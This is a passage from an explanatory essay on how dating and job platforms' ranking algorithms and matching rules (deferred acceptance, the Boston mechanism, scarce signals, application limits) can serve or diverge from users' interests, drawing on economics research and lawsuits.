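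Ershov and colleagues suggest that dating websites gave married people better alternatives, which led some to leave. In their account, apps then made searching even easier but gave people less information about each other, so users kept looking and fewer matches became marriages. Fewer marriages would also mean fewer divorces, so the fall in divorces doesn't show that couples were happier. The researchers did not observe marriage quality, and the surveys they cite have mixed results on whether couples who met online are more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same. They also describe a study of Tinder's early promotion through college fraternities and sororities, which found more sexual activity but no evidence of an effect on relationship quality.

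The results are much less certain than they appear from the percentages. Ershov and colleagues acknowledge that their method rests on strong assumptions, that they can't identify how dating platforms affected marriage, and that the findings don't show whether people became better or worse off. Their instruments were also weak, scoring between 2 and 3 on a standard measure of strength for the main results, while economists usually look for at least 10. It is reassuring that using other distances gave stronger instruments and effects in the same direction, and that using randomly chosen counties gave no effect. Without the instruments, however, there was no significant link between platform use and marriages or divorces.

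A regional event could also mislead the researchers. If a large employer closed, people in several neighbouring counties might spend more time on dating apps and postpone their weddings. The researchers would then attribute some of the fall in weddings to the apps, even though they adjusted for local income. They also looked only one year ahead, so they could not distinguish people who search for longer and marry later from people who never marry.

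Even if the estimates are right, they don't isolate the effect of optimising matches. The study compares places with higher and lower use of dating platforms. More use brings a larger pool of partners, faster searching and less informative profiles, all of which could affect marriage whatever the ranking algorithm maximised. The study also combines all platforms in each period, including ones with different objectives. Comparing websites with apps doesn't isolate the effect either, because app users were much younger and the data came from different sources and years.

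A platform could isolate the effect by extending the Houston test. It would use a match-maximising algorithm in some randomly chosen cities and a different one in others. A year later, it would ask a sample of users, including those who had deleted the app, whether they were in a relationship. If 10% of users under one algorithm and 11% under the other were in a relationship, the platform would need about 15,000 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if users in the same city tended to have similar results. An app with 800,000 active users could collect that many, provided it kept both algorithms unchanged for the year.

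## Platforms that earn while users keep searching

If few of a dating app's users find partners, the firm may be using a bad proxy in good faith, or it may have a conflict of interest and profit at its users' expense. Users' poor results may not show which explanation is right, so it helps to work out when a firm gains by keeping people single.

### What a successful match costs the platform

People who pay for dating apps spend about $18 to $19 a month, according to Michigan Public's *The dating app paradox*. Suppose the fee is $20 a month and a subscriber has a 5% chance each month of finding a partner and leaving. The average subscriber then stays for 20 months and pays $400, which is the monthly fee divided by the monthly chance of success. If the firm doubles that chance to 10%, revenue per user falls to $200, and it needs twice as many sign-ups to earn the same amount.

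Recruitment firms can have this problem too. *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by two marketing researchers, describes a recruiting executive who complained that his firm's technology satisfied clients faster than his sales team could replace them. The firm decided to try less effective technology.

The simple formula leaves out people who give up and people who join because a friend found a partner. Let *f* be the fee, *p* the monthly chance of finding a partner and *q* the monthly chance of giving up. If each user who finds a partner brings in *w* new subscribers, who bring in others at the same rate, total revenue per original user is:

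*f* / (*q* + (1 − *w*)*p*)

The table uses a $20 fee and assumes that fewer people give up when the service works better.

| Find a partner each month | Give up each month | Revenue, no word of mouth | Revenue, one new subscriber per two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | $100 | $105 |
| 5% | 7% | $167 | $211 |
| 10% | 4% | $143 | $222 |

Very poor service loses money with or without word of mouth, because people quit. Without word of mouth, the firm earns most from the middling service, but with enough of it, the best service earns the most. The two services earn the same when ten successes bring in four new subscribers, so the firm's incentive depends on a referral rate that outsiders don't know.

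The firm could also charge more for a better service. In the simplest example, it would lose nothing by doubling the chance of success if it could also double the fee.

### When better technology lowers profit

Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, model firms that choose how effective their matchmaking will be. They find that when users value the service highly, firms with more power over prices offer worse matchmaking, even though they could charge for improving it. A firm that can charge $100 a month loses more when a user finds a match early than one that can charge only $10.

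The result depends on users paying for as long as they search. A large pool of users adds to the problem, because each user who stays makes the service more useful to the others. Competition gives firms a reason to improve, but a weaker one when users are patient and will accept a cheap, slow service.

Wu and Padmanabhan stress in the INSEAD article that they are not accusing firms of deliberately providing poor technology. They suggest charging a commission on success, or a large upfront fee covering a longer period. A recruiter can usually find out whether a client has hired someone, but a couple could avoid a commission by deleting the app and saying nothing.

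Gieselmann's *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (2025) shows how a monopoly platform could use data about its users to prolong their search. In her model, everyone agrees on who is desirable, and the platform recommends one person to each user in each period.

For example, suppose a match is worth $400 to each person if both are popular, $200 if only one is, and $100 if neither is. Three less popular users join for every popular one, and everyone pays $50 a month. The platform could match everyone with someone equally popular in the first month. But it earns more if only a quarter of the people it recommends to popular users are popular. A popular user who holds out for another popular user then expects to search for four months and pay $200, which leaves $200 of the $400. He would get as much by accepting a less popular person now, so he is just willing to keep searching.

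Half of the people the platform recommends to less popular users are also less popular, and the other half are popular users who will reject them. The less popular users search for two months on average and pay $100, the full value of their match.

| Pricing and recommendations | Revenue from one popular and three less popular users | What the four users keep after fees |
|---|---|---|
| $50 a month, suitable match at once | $200 | $500 |
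| $50 a month, with unsuitable recommendations | $500 | $200 |
| Personal fees of $400 and $100, suitable match at once | $700 | $0 |

The argument depends on the platform being unable to charge each user what a good match is worth to them. If it could, it would match everyone immediately, though users would gain nothing overall. Gieselmann gives several reasons why it may not be able to charge that much. Apple's app store caps a single purchase at $999.99, and many people won't pay large sums online. A platform funded by advertising may also prefer to prolong the search rather than show too many advertisements at once. If users overestimate their own appeal, they will also underestimate how many monthly fees they will pay.

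To use this strategy, the platform has to predict who will reject whom. For that, it only needs to know how popular people are, which the speed-dating research found easier to predict than compatibility. However, in Gieselmann's model a fixed number of people arrive in each period, so poor service can't reduce sign-ups by damaging the platform's reputation. The word-of-mouth example suggests that this omission matters a great deal.

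*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models a platform whose users have different tastes. Couples learn only gradually how well they suit each other, and they can break up and return to the platform. In the model, faster search raises the platform's profit, but better information about fit lowers it.

Suppose that a dating platform is free to join but charges $30 for each return, and that half of all couples break up and return. New users then return once on average and pay a total of $30. If better information cuts break-ups to 40%, the average total falls to $20. Faster search makes people more willing to leave a mediocre partner, because they can find another sooner. If this raises break-ups to 60%, the average total rises to $45.

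Antler and colleagues find that users gain from both faster search and better information, partly because the platform lowers its fee in response. The platform gains only from faster search. This result depends on the first use being free, so that all revenue comes from people who return. If people paid to join, a platform known for accurate recommendations could charge them more, which might make up for the revenue lost when fewer people return.

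An app that introduces people quickly but gives them little information about compatibility would fit this model. However, the app would look the same if the firm had tried hard to predict compatibility and failed, as the researchers in the speed-dating study did.

### Maximising the number of people who come back

*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that maximises the number of users who return. People who get a terrible match give up on the service and people who get a perfect one no longer need it, so mediocre matches bring the most people back. If match quality *u* runs from 0 to 1 and the chance of returning is *u*(1 − *u*), the most users return when everyone gets a match of quality 0.5.

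The *price of anarchy* is the total match quality such a platform provides in the worst case, divided by the best achievable total. Abeliuk and colleagues prove that it has a lower bound that depends on how users respond to their matches but not on the number of users. In the example, the bound is about 0.18, so a platform of any size would provide at least about 18% of the best achievable total, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

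Adding competition to the model changes the platform's incentives. Someone who wants to date again returns to the same platform with probability *u*, and otherwise goes to a rival and seldom comes back. The platform would now rather she stay a long time with a good partner than leave for a rival after a mediocre match. In the same example, the match quality it prefers rises to about 0.71 if 10% of lost users return in each period, and to about 0.90 if only 1% do. As this share approaches zero, the preferred quality approaches 1.

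This requires users to have a real alternative and to judge a platform by the match it gave them. Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, Match.com, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), so a disappointed user may move to another of its apps. Gieselmann also cites evidence that users see even Tinder and Bumble as nearly independent services rather than substitutes.

Abeliuk and colleagues also ran an experiment with 287 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played a game in which an algorithm assigned them planets to mine for money. In each of ten rounds, they could keep their planet, ask for another, or quit and take 6 cents for each remaining round. Keeping a planet stood for staying with a partner. One algorithm maximised players' total earnings, while the other maximised requests for a new planet and learned from players' choices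 which payoffs prompted them.

Players earned up to twice as much with the first algorithm, though the gap was smaller when good planets were plentiful. The second algorithm did worse than random assignment. Its players made at least 50% more requests for a new planet, but not significantly more of them quit. When good planets were scarcest, they earned on average only what they could have had by refusing to play.

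The second algorithm learned to provide poor matches although nobody had programmed it to. A real platform has less control than the experimenters, who knew each planet's average payoff and used planets that couldn't reject anyone. Players also couldn't discourage their friends from playing. The experiment did not include rival platforms, so the finding that competition helps users comes only from the mathematical model.

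### Recommendations designed to retain users

Some researchers propose that platforms optimise for retention, the share of users who stay from one period to the next. In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) call retention the ultimate goal of most matching platforms. In data from a large dating platform, they found that users with few matches were much more likely to leave by the next month, and that the first few matches seemed to matter most.

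Their method estimates how much a match would raise each person's chance of staying, and ranks profiles by the combined gain for both people. Suppose another match would raise a popular user's chance of staying from 95% to 96%, and an overlooked user's from 60% to 75%. If the person viewing the list is equally likely to match with either user and would gain equally from either match, the method ranks the overlooked user higher.

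In a simulation with invented users, the new method retained more people than maximising matches did, though it produced only about 70% as many matches. Maximising matches retained about the same share of users as random recommendations. The researchers then ran a simulation based on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from a Japanese dating platform, with retention estimated from 60,000 other records. Matches were much rarer in this simulation, and maximising them worked better than random recommendations, but the new method still retained the most users.

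The researchers did not test the method on live users, and its benefits may be smaller in practice. People who are losing interest are more likely to leave, and they probably also get fewer matches because they look at fewer profiles. Giving them another match might not make them stay.

Retention in the Japanese data meant logging in again the next month. Someone who found a partner in February and stopped using the app counted as a loss in March, just like someone who had given up. The table uses 100 invented users to show why this matters.

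| Ranking | Found a partner and left | Gave up | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| New ranking A | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| New ranking B | 5 | 25 | 70 |

Both new rankings raise retention from 50% to 70%, ranking A because fewer users leave discouraged and ranking B mostly because fewer find partners. A system that learned only from logins would score them equally. If users with many matches began to leave because they had found partners, the system would learn that more matches reduce retention and would direct matches to other users.

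Retention is a safer measure for users with no matches, since they can't have left because they met a partner on the app. Helping them get a first match probably serves both them and the platform. Users' interests are more likely to diverge from the platform's when they are already meeting people.

Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tested a similar idea with live users on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job platform where recruiters send messages to recommended candidates. The existing system ranked candidates by their chance of a match, in which the recruiter writes and the candidate replies. The new system moved candidates up if they had received fewer than three recent messages and were reasonably likely to match. The boost was smaller for candidates who already appeared often near the top of recruiters' lists.

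The experiment ran from 10 November to 8 December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The platform counted previously active candidates as lost if they did not log in during those four weeks. The odds of being lost were 4.3% lower among candidates shown to recruiters with the new ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). If 20% of candidates would otherwise have left, this would reduce the share to 19.3%. Matches rose by an estimated 5.4%, which was not significant either. There was no sign that more companies left.

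The test may have understated the effect. About 20,900 candidates appeared to recruiters with the old ranking and 20,400 to recruiters with the new one, but roughly 14,000 appeared to both, so their outcomes counted in both groups and made the groups look more alike. Among candidates who appeared under only one ranking, the odds of being lost were 5.2% lower with the new ranking, but this estimate was even less certain (p = 0.223).

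Retention did not measure users' success here either. A candidate who got a job and stopped logging in counted as a lost user, and a match meant only an exchange of messages. The new ranking may well have helped overlooked candidates, but to find out, the platform would have to check whether more of them got suitable jobs.

### The dispute over addictive design

On Valentine's Day 2024, six users sued Match Group in a federal court in California. *Dateless?* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that they accused the company of designing game-like features to lock users into "a perpetual pay-to-play loop". They claimed the company profits from compulsive use while promising to help people find relationships.

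Match Group called the claims "preposterous" and said countless users had started relationships and deleted its apps, according to Top Class Actions' *Oksayan, et al. v. MatchGroup Inc* (2024). In December 2024 a judge put the lawsuit on hold and sent the dispute to arbitration, as the apps' terms of service required. The users must pursue their claims individually, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024). The judge did not decide whether the claims were true, and there appears to be no later ruling.

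Many users have similar suspicions. Michigan Public describes a viral video whose maker argued that Hinge was putting desirable matches behind a paywall. A commenter on the Top Class Actions page reported receiving eight likes on the day their subscription ran out.

Match Group replies that its business depends on "successful outcomes" rather than on keeping people engaged, because satisfied users recommend its apps. In its results for 2025, it described its aim as helping people "connect and then step away". The argument is plausible, since word of mouth can make the best service the most profitable. But success stories alone can't show that it is right, because a platform that slowed its users' searches would still produce many couples. Users' frustration is also weak evidence that platforms slow searches deliberately, since good partners are hard to find and compatibility is hard to predict.

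Other legal cases reveal little about how the company ranks profiles. Match Group agreed to pay $14 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case over Match.com's six-month guarantee, cancellation process and handling of disputed charges (Levine, 2026, *Match Group $14M FTC Settlement (Match.com)*). A firm can treat subscribers badly in these ways without making their matches worse.

Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says* reports on a user who alleges that Match.com advertises its "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that they cost extra. Charging for such matches gives a firm a reason to predict compatibility well, because people may stop paying if the predictions are poor, but also a reason to keep good matches out of the ordinary service.

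### What a platform's own records could settle

The best evidence would come from tests in which a change helped users but cost the firm money. Suppose a new ranking raised the share of users in a relationship a year later from 10% to 11% but cut subscription revenue by 3%. If managers knew both results and rejected the ranking because of the revenue, they were putting the firm's goal ahead of their users'. If nobody had measured relationships and managers rejected the ranking because it produced fewer matches, a bad proxy would be the better explanation. A single decision could have other causes, such as a safety problem, so investigators should look at a series of decisions.

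Investigators could also check the suspicion that the app holds back likes until a user's subscription expires, to win the customer back. The app records when each like was given and when the recipient could first see it. If likes given weeks earlier regularly appeared just after subscriptions ended, the app was probably delaying them for this purpose. Delay alone would not prove this, because the algorithm that Rios and colleagues tested also held back some admirers, to produce more matches. Investigators would need to know whether the program used subscription dates and what its designers had told it to maximise.

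A survey asking new subscribers whether a friend's success persuaded them to join would help estimate *w*, the number of subscribers each success brings in. If *w* were high, Match Group would have good reason to help people leave with a partner. Investigators would still have to check its tests, because managers with quarterly revenue targets might ignore a benefit that takes years to arrive.

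## How economists design rules instead of maximising a measure

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people's own choices lead to a good result. A dating app that ranks profiles to produce more matches needs a good measure of who is worth meeting, because it makes that judgement for its users. A mechanism designer leaves the judgement to the users and decides only what they may do, such as how many people they may write to. This is indirect optimisation, because nobody has to score the couples. People can game rules as well as scores, so designers especially value strategy-proof rules, under which nobody can gain by misstating their preferences.

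### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, began with a college that has more applicants than places. Offering places only to the best-qualified applicants won't generally work well, because the college doesn't know which of them would come. Their solution is *deferred acceptance*. In the version for schools, each student submits a ranked list of schools, and each school has a priority order for students, which might depend on test scores or where students live.

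1. Each student applies to the first school on their list.
2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list.
4. Each school compares its new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the others.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no rejected student has a school left to try. The schools then admit everyone they are holding.

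Suppose three schools, A, B and C, have one place each. Students 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, and student 3 ranks them B, A, C. School A's priority order is 1, 2, 3, and school B's is 2, 3, 1. School C will take anyone.

| Round | New applications | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 to A, 3 to B | 1 | 3 | Nobody |
| 2 | 2 to B | 1 | 2 | Nobody |
| 3 | 3 to A | 1 | 2 | Nobody |
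| 4 | 3 to C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The result is *stable*, which means no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. Student 3 would rather be at B, but B has a student with higher priority. The procedure always gives a stable result, because a student who prefers some school to her own has already applied there and lost to students with higher priority, and a school only replaces the students it is holding with ones it ranks higher.

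Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof for the students. Student 2 loses nothing by trying A first, because B's acceptance of student 3 is only provisional and student 2 can still displace him. But no stable procedure is strategy-proof for schools that admit several students each. This didn't matter in Boston, because the district set the schools' priorities, but it could in hiring, where employers have their own preferences and may misreport them.

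### A rule that maximises reported first choices

Until 2005, Boston's procedure for assigning school places began with students' first choices. Each school permanently admitted the students who had ranked it first, in order of priority, until it was full. The procedure then considered the remaining students' second choices for any places left, and so on.

If the students rank honestly, student 1 gets A and student 3 gets B in the first round. Student 2 then finds B full and ends up at C, although she has higher priority at B than student 3. If she had ranked B first, she would have got B, and student 3 would have gone to C.

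| Procedure and lists | Assignment | Reported first choices granted | True first choices granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all honest | 1 at A, 2 at C, 3 at B | 2 | 2 |
| Boston, student 2 ranks B first | 1 at A, 2 at B, 3 at C | 2 | 1 |
| Deferred acceptance, all honest | 1 at A, 2 at B, 3 at C | 1 | 1 |

For any set of lists, the Boston procedure maximises a proxy, the number of students who get the school they listed first. When student 2 adapts her list, this number stays at two but the number of students who get their true first choice falls to one, which is an adversarial Goodhart effect. An official who compared the second row with the third would think Boston had done better, even though every student goes to the same school in both.

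When students rank schools honestly, the Boston mechanism gives more of them their first choice than deferred acceptance does. But the result isn't stable, and student 2 has a strong reason to misreport her preferences if she understands the rules. If she doesn't, she loses a place to a student with a weaker claim to it.

### Strategic ranking in Boston and Chicago

Boston's own school guide told parents to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of their "first choice". A parents' group in the west of the city more specifically advised ranking a popular school first only with a less popular, "safe" school second. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) used the group's advice to find families who had ranked schools badly, without needing to know which schools they really preferred.

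They called a school overdemanded if more students ranked it first than it had places. Such a school fills up in the first round, so nobody can get it as a second choice, and students who list it second only delay their application to their third choice. Of the 15,135 students they studied, 2,910 (19%) had ranked two overdemanded schools first and second. About 27% of these (782 students) got no place through the procedure. Deleting the second school would have got 63 of them into another school on their list.

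Those 63 are only 0.4% of all students, but the figure leaves out every other way of ranking badly, and the families who avoided the mistake by giving up on a school they wanted. The researchers couldn't estimate how many did that because they didn't know anyone's true preferences. They argued that a strategy-proof rule would be fairer to families who didn't know how to rank schools strategically, and the city voted to adopt deferred acceptance in July 2005.

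*School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2013) describes a more abrupt change in Chicago. In 2009, about 14,000 children had already ranked the city's nine selective high schools when officials noticed that some high scorers were missing out purely because of the order of their lists. The officials asked everyone to rank the schools again under a new procedure. People could manipulate that one too, though Pathak and Sönmez prove that it was vulnerable in fewer situations than the old one.

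### What happened after England's ban

England's 2007 admissions code banned "first preference first" rules, the best known of which is Boston's. *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance* (Terrier, Pathak and Ren, 2024) compared 16 local authorities that had to switch to deferred acceptance with 49 that already used it.

Where competition for schools was strong, the old rule had raised the official measure of success, the share of families who got their stated first choice, by 26 percentage points. After the ban, this share fell by 8 points in the competitive areas that switched, compared with areas that hadn't needed to switch. The fall doesn't show that families did worse, because parents who no longer have to play safe will name schools that are harder to get into. In a survey two years before the ban, 5% of parents across England said they hadn't applied to a school they favoured,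 and another 5% said they hadn't listed schools in their real order.

The reform didn't help poorer children as its designers had hoped. These children already went to schools that contributed less to pupils' exam results than better-off children's schools did, and the reform widened this gap by 7.7%. Their chance of attending a selective school, relative to better-off children's, fell by 1.1 percentage points, and by 2.5 points in competitive areas. Terrier and colleagues suggest that under the old rule, well-informed parents had often avoided selective schools, sometimes wrongly, because if their first choice rejected them they could also lose a good second choice. This left places for poorer children who ranked schools honestly. Once everyone could safely rank schools honestly, better-off children applied too, and selective schools' admission tests favoured them.

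The researchers had no individual lists, so they inferred this explanation from where children ended up. They found no widening of the achievement gap three years later. Still, a strategy-proof rule applies whatever priorities it is given, so the results will favour better-off children if the priorities do.

### Short lists and official success rates

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only if students can list every school they would accept. Suppose the district in the example allows just one school per list. Student 2 can't risk naming A, so she names B, and student 3 names C. All three students get the same schools as before, but these are now their reported first choices, so the official success rate rises from 33% to 100%.

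Many English parents face a milder version of this. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Secondary school admissions system is still a work in progress*, about half of local authorities let them rank no more than three schools. The article calls high first-choice rates a "hollow achievement" if parents' lists don't reflect what they really want. These rates are still the headline result of the Department for Education's annual statistics, *Primary and secondary school applications and offers*. In 2026, 83.6% of applicants to secondary schools got their first preference. London's rate has consistently been below 75%, but families there have more schools within reach and can usually list six, compared with three in most other regions. Judging authorities by this figure would give them a reason to let parents list fewer schools.

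Designers still need measures to decide whether a rule is working. It helps if the measure doesn't affect school assignments, because parents then can't change their child's place by changing the measure. But officials may still choose rules that score well on it.

Some people misreport even when honesty is safe. Student 3 might list only C because he expects A and B to reject him. He loses nothing if he is right, but if student 2 moves away before the assignment, student 3 misses a place at B that an honest list would have won him. Lists like his also make popular schools look less popular than they are, so even under a strategy-proof rule, the number of applications is only a proxy for demand.

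### Stability and people's welfare

A stable result may not be the best one for the students. Suppose student 1 ranks B first and A second, while students 2 and 3 both rank A first and B second, and everyone ranks C last. School A's priority order is 1, 3, 2 and school B's is 2, 1, 3. Deferred acceptance sends student 1 to A, student 2 to B and student 3 to C. Students 1 and 2 would both gain by swapping, and student 3 would still be at C. But student 3 has higher priority at A than student 2, so he could object to the swap. The economists offered Boston both deferred acceptance and another strategy-proof procedure, *top trading cycles*, which would make the swap anyway.

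There can also be several stable results, and they can differ greatly in how well each side does. *Note Two Sided Matching Theory* (2025) gives an example with five men and four women. If the men propose, the four who find partners get their first or second choice, while the women get anything from their second choice to their fifth. If the women propose, three of them get their first choice and the fourth gets her second, but three of the men get their last choice and another gets his third.

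Deferred acceptance also ignores how strongly people prefer one school to another. Suppose all three students prefer A to B and B to C, some more strongly than others, and the schools decide by lottery.

| Student | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Expected value, deferred acceptance | Expected value, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
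| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Under deferred acceptance, each student has a one-in-three chance of each school. Under the Boston procedure, student 3 does better by falsely ranking B first and getting it for certain, which leaves each of the others with a one-in-two chance of A. All three gain because the false ranking shows that student 3 minds missing A less than the others do.

The advantage depends on students predicting each other's choices. Terrier and colleagues report that several studies of real school systems found some overall benefit from the Boston procedure, but that one study found the opposite when it accounted for parents' mistaken beliefs about their chances. Pathak and Sönmez think that which of the two procedures is more efficient depends heavily on the circumstances.

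### When people don't yet know whom they want

All these procedures start from ranked lists, which people can write only if they know enough about their options. Parents can visit five schools and rank them, but the man on the dating app can't rank a thousand women he has never met. The speed-dating research suggests that no questionnaire could rank them for him.

American hospitals and new doctors began using a procedure equivalent to deferred acceptance about a decade before Gale and Shapley described it, but they hold interviews before submitting their rankings. *Information Technologies and the Search for Top Talent in Competitive Job Markets* describes how doctors can now easily send many applications, which makes it hard for hospitals to decide whom to interview. A good matching procedure can't make up for a poor choice of interviewees, and a firm with a single bookkeeping vacancy has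 no such procedure to join.

Kanoria and Saban, in *Facilitating the Search for Partners on Matching Platforms*, model a market in which people must make an effort to find out how much they like someone. If workers greatly outnumber employers and either side can make the first approach, the workers make it. They are rejected so often that they can't be selective, and they often apply without looking closely. If the platform lets only employers make the first approach, a worker who receives an offer knows that accepting it will complete the match, so she has good reason to look closely at the employer. In the model, workers gain a lot from this rule and employers lose a little.

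The dating app Bumble has used a rule of this kind, requiring women to start conversations with men. Kanoria and Saban also cite a study of TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, which redesigned its site in 2014 so that clients approached workers instead of workers bidding for jobs. Searching took less effort and the number of matches rose, though TaskRabbit made other changes at the same time.

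### Scarce signals of interest

Platforms can also help people show whom they like most by letting them mark a few requests as special. Suppose a man asks ten women for a date and is keen on two of them. If he can mark two requests and does so honestly, a woman who gets a mark can be certain he is keen on her. If he can mark eight, he will probably use the other six marks too, and the chance that he is keen on a woman he marks falls to 25%. With ten marks, the chance is 20%, the same as with no marks. In Spence's model, a signal works because it is easier for able people to send. Here, everyone who uses a mark gives up the same thing, the chance to use it on someone else.

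Lee and Niederle (2014), in *Propose with a rose?*, tested such marks with 613 people at two online events run by a South Korean dating company. Over five days, each participant could send up to ten date requests and attach a "virtual rose" to some of them. A randomly chosen 20% had eight roses, and everyone else had two. Participants then had four days to accept or decline the requests they received.

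A rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or about 20%, after allowing for differences between the people involved. The researchers sorted participants into three groups using the company's private score of how desirable each member was. Roses had no effect on the most desirable group, but raised acceptance by 7.8 points in the middle one. They worked particularly well when the sender was more desirable than the recipient, who might otherwise have doubted the interest was serious.

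Women with eight roses got an average of 0.71 dates from requests they sent, compared with 0.38 for women with two. The difference overstates the effect of a platform giving everybody eight. The company hadn't told participants that some people had extra roses, so recipients probably thought each rose was scarcer than it was.

The roses may also have created dates instead of just moving them from one person to another. Among people in the middle group with up to three requests, those who received a rose accepted 0.26 more requests than those who didn't, though this estimate is only weakly significant and comes almost entirely from men. A date here meant that the company sent two people each other's phone numbers. The study has no data on what happened after that, so it doesn't show whether roses lead to better relationships.

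Many participants used their roses badly. About 69% of women and 32% of men sent some requests without a rose while they had roses left, and about 30% of all roses went to the most desirable group, where they had no effect. A rule can help people who understand it while doing little for everyone else, as Boston's parents found.

The American Economic Association has run a similar scheme for new economists since 2006. Each candidate can signal interest to two employers. The association advises candidates to pick employers who would interview them only if they received a signal, rather than simply their top two choices. A survey found that candidates who sent a signal were more likely to get an interview, but Lee and Niederle point out that it covered few volunteers and couldn't fully account for how good they were. The effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the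 roses.

Platforms can also make a signal scarce by charging for it. *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) studies an online labour market where freelancers' free statements about how much work they could take on had become uninformative. The platform let freelancers pay for an "available now" badge and showed it to a random selection of employers. Those employers approached badge holders more often, and matching became more efficient.

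### Limits and prices on applications

Signals help an employer choose among many applications, but they don't reduce the number of applications. An applicant has little reason to consider how her application affects the other applicants. Suppose applicants' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer can always spot the best. With *A* applicants, the best has an average quality of *A*/(*A* + 1), which is 0.980 for 50 applicants and 0.990 for 100. Going from 50 to 100 applicants barely improves the hire, but it halves each applicant's chance of getting the job.

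Horton and Vasserman, in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, tested a limit on job applications in an online labour market. Over four months, they randomly divided about 46,000 job posts into two groups. Posts in one group closed to new applicants once they had 50 active applications or had been open for five days. Employers could reopen a post by pressing a button, but only about 7% did.

The limit affected few posts, but the most crowded 10% of posts attracted about 40% of all applications. *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024), a later version of the study, reports that the limit reduced applications by 11%. It had no detectable effect on whether employers hired anyone, on wages or hours, or on the feedback employers gave afterwards. Feedback is a rough check on quality, because ratings can become inflated, as they did in the data that Filippas,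 Horton and Golden studied. But so few employers pressed the button, which also suggests that they didn't miss the extra applicants.

Applications to the limited posts were about 17% more likely to succeed. The number of hires didn't change, but people wasted less time on hopeless applications and could apply elsewhere.

The limit favours fast applicants. On this platform, applications most often arrived about half an hour after a job appeared, and software that applies automatically could fill all 50 places before a careful applicant finished reading the post. Drawing 50 at random from everyone who applied within two days would remove the advantage of speed, but it would bring back the wasted applications.

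A platform can instead charge for each application. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* examines an online labour market that did so. Workers applied for fewer jobs, chose ones that suited them better and put more effort into standing out. They also became more cautious, favouring jobs that needed skills they already had, and were less likely to apply to employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. A charge therefore improves today's matches partly by discouraging workers from exploring jobs that might lead them to a better line of work. It is also harder on people with little money than giving everyone the same number of roses.

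Giving people information is a gentler approach. In experiments on a large job platform, Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026, *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*) found that showing jobseekers how many people had already applied directed them towards less crowded vacancies. But it also increased the total number of applications, so it spread congestion more than it reduced it.

### Showing each person fewer candidates

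Dating platforms can limit how many candidates their members see. In *Competing by Restricting Choice*, Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim (2017) set out to explain why eHarmony could charge over 25% more than Match.com, even though it let members see at most seven new candidates at a time and Match.com let them see thousands. Seeing more candidates improves a person's chance of finding someone they like. But if those candidates also see more people, each of them is less likely to choose that person. Halaburda and colleagues call these the choice effect and the competition effect, and find that which one is stronger depends on how content someone is to stay single.

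In a simplified version, everyone sees the same number of candidates and may choose one, and a couple forms only if two people choose each other. The value of a partner is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people's tastes are unrelated. The table compares a platform whose users value being single at 0 with one whose users value it at 0.8 and so choose only candidates they value above 0.8.

| Candidates each person sees | Chance of a partner, single life worth 0 | Expected value | Chance of a partner, single life worth 0.8 | Expected value |
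|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.33 | 6% | 0.807 |
| 7 | 14% | 0.13 | 9% | 0.811 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.808 |

People who badly want a partner do best with very few candidates, while people who are happy alone gain from having more, up to a point, because they would turn most of them down. A platform that restricts choice can therefore survive alongside one that offers more candidates, and can charge a higher price. The higher price also keeps out people who are in no hurry to find a partner, which improves the chances of those who join.

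The platform in this model can choose the few candidates at random, so it doesn't need to know anything about compatibility. The argument also doesn't require people to find a large choice confusing. But Halaburda and colleagues didn't test the model on real users, and eHarmony's members may have paid more because they believed its claims about its algorithm. The benefit also depends on users not looking elsewhere, because if someone's seven candidates are each using three other apps, those candidates have as much choice as ever.

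A platform testing such a limit would have to apply it to whole cities. If it limited only a random tenth of a city's users, those users would have less choice while the people they liked still had plenty. The limit would then look harmful even if applying it to everyone would make everyone better off.

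## How reinforcement learning limits the pursuit of a reward

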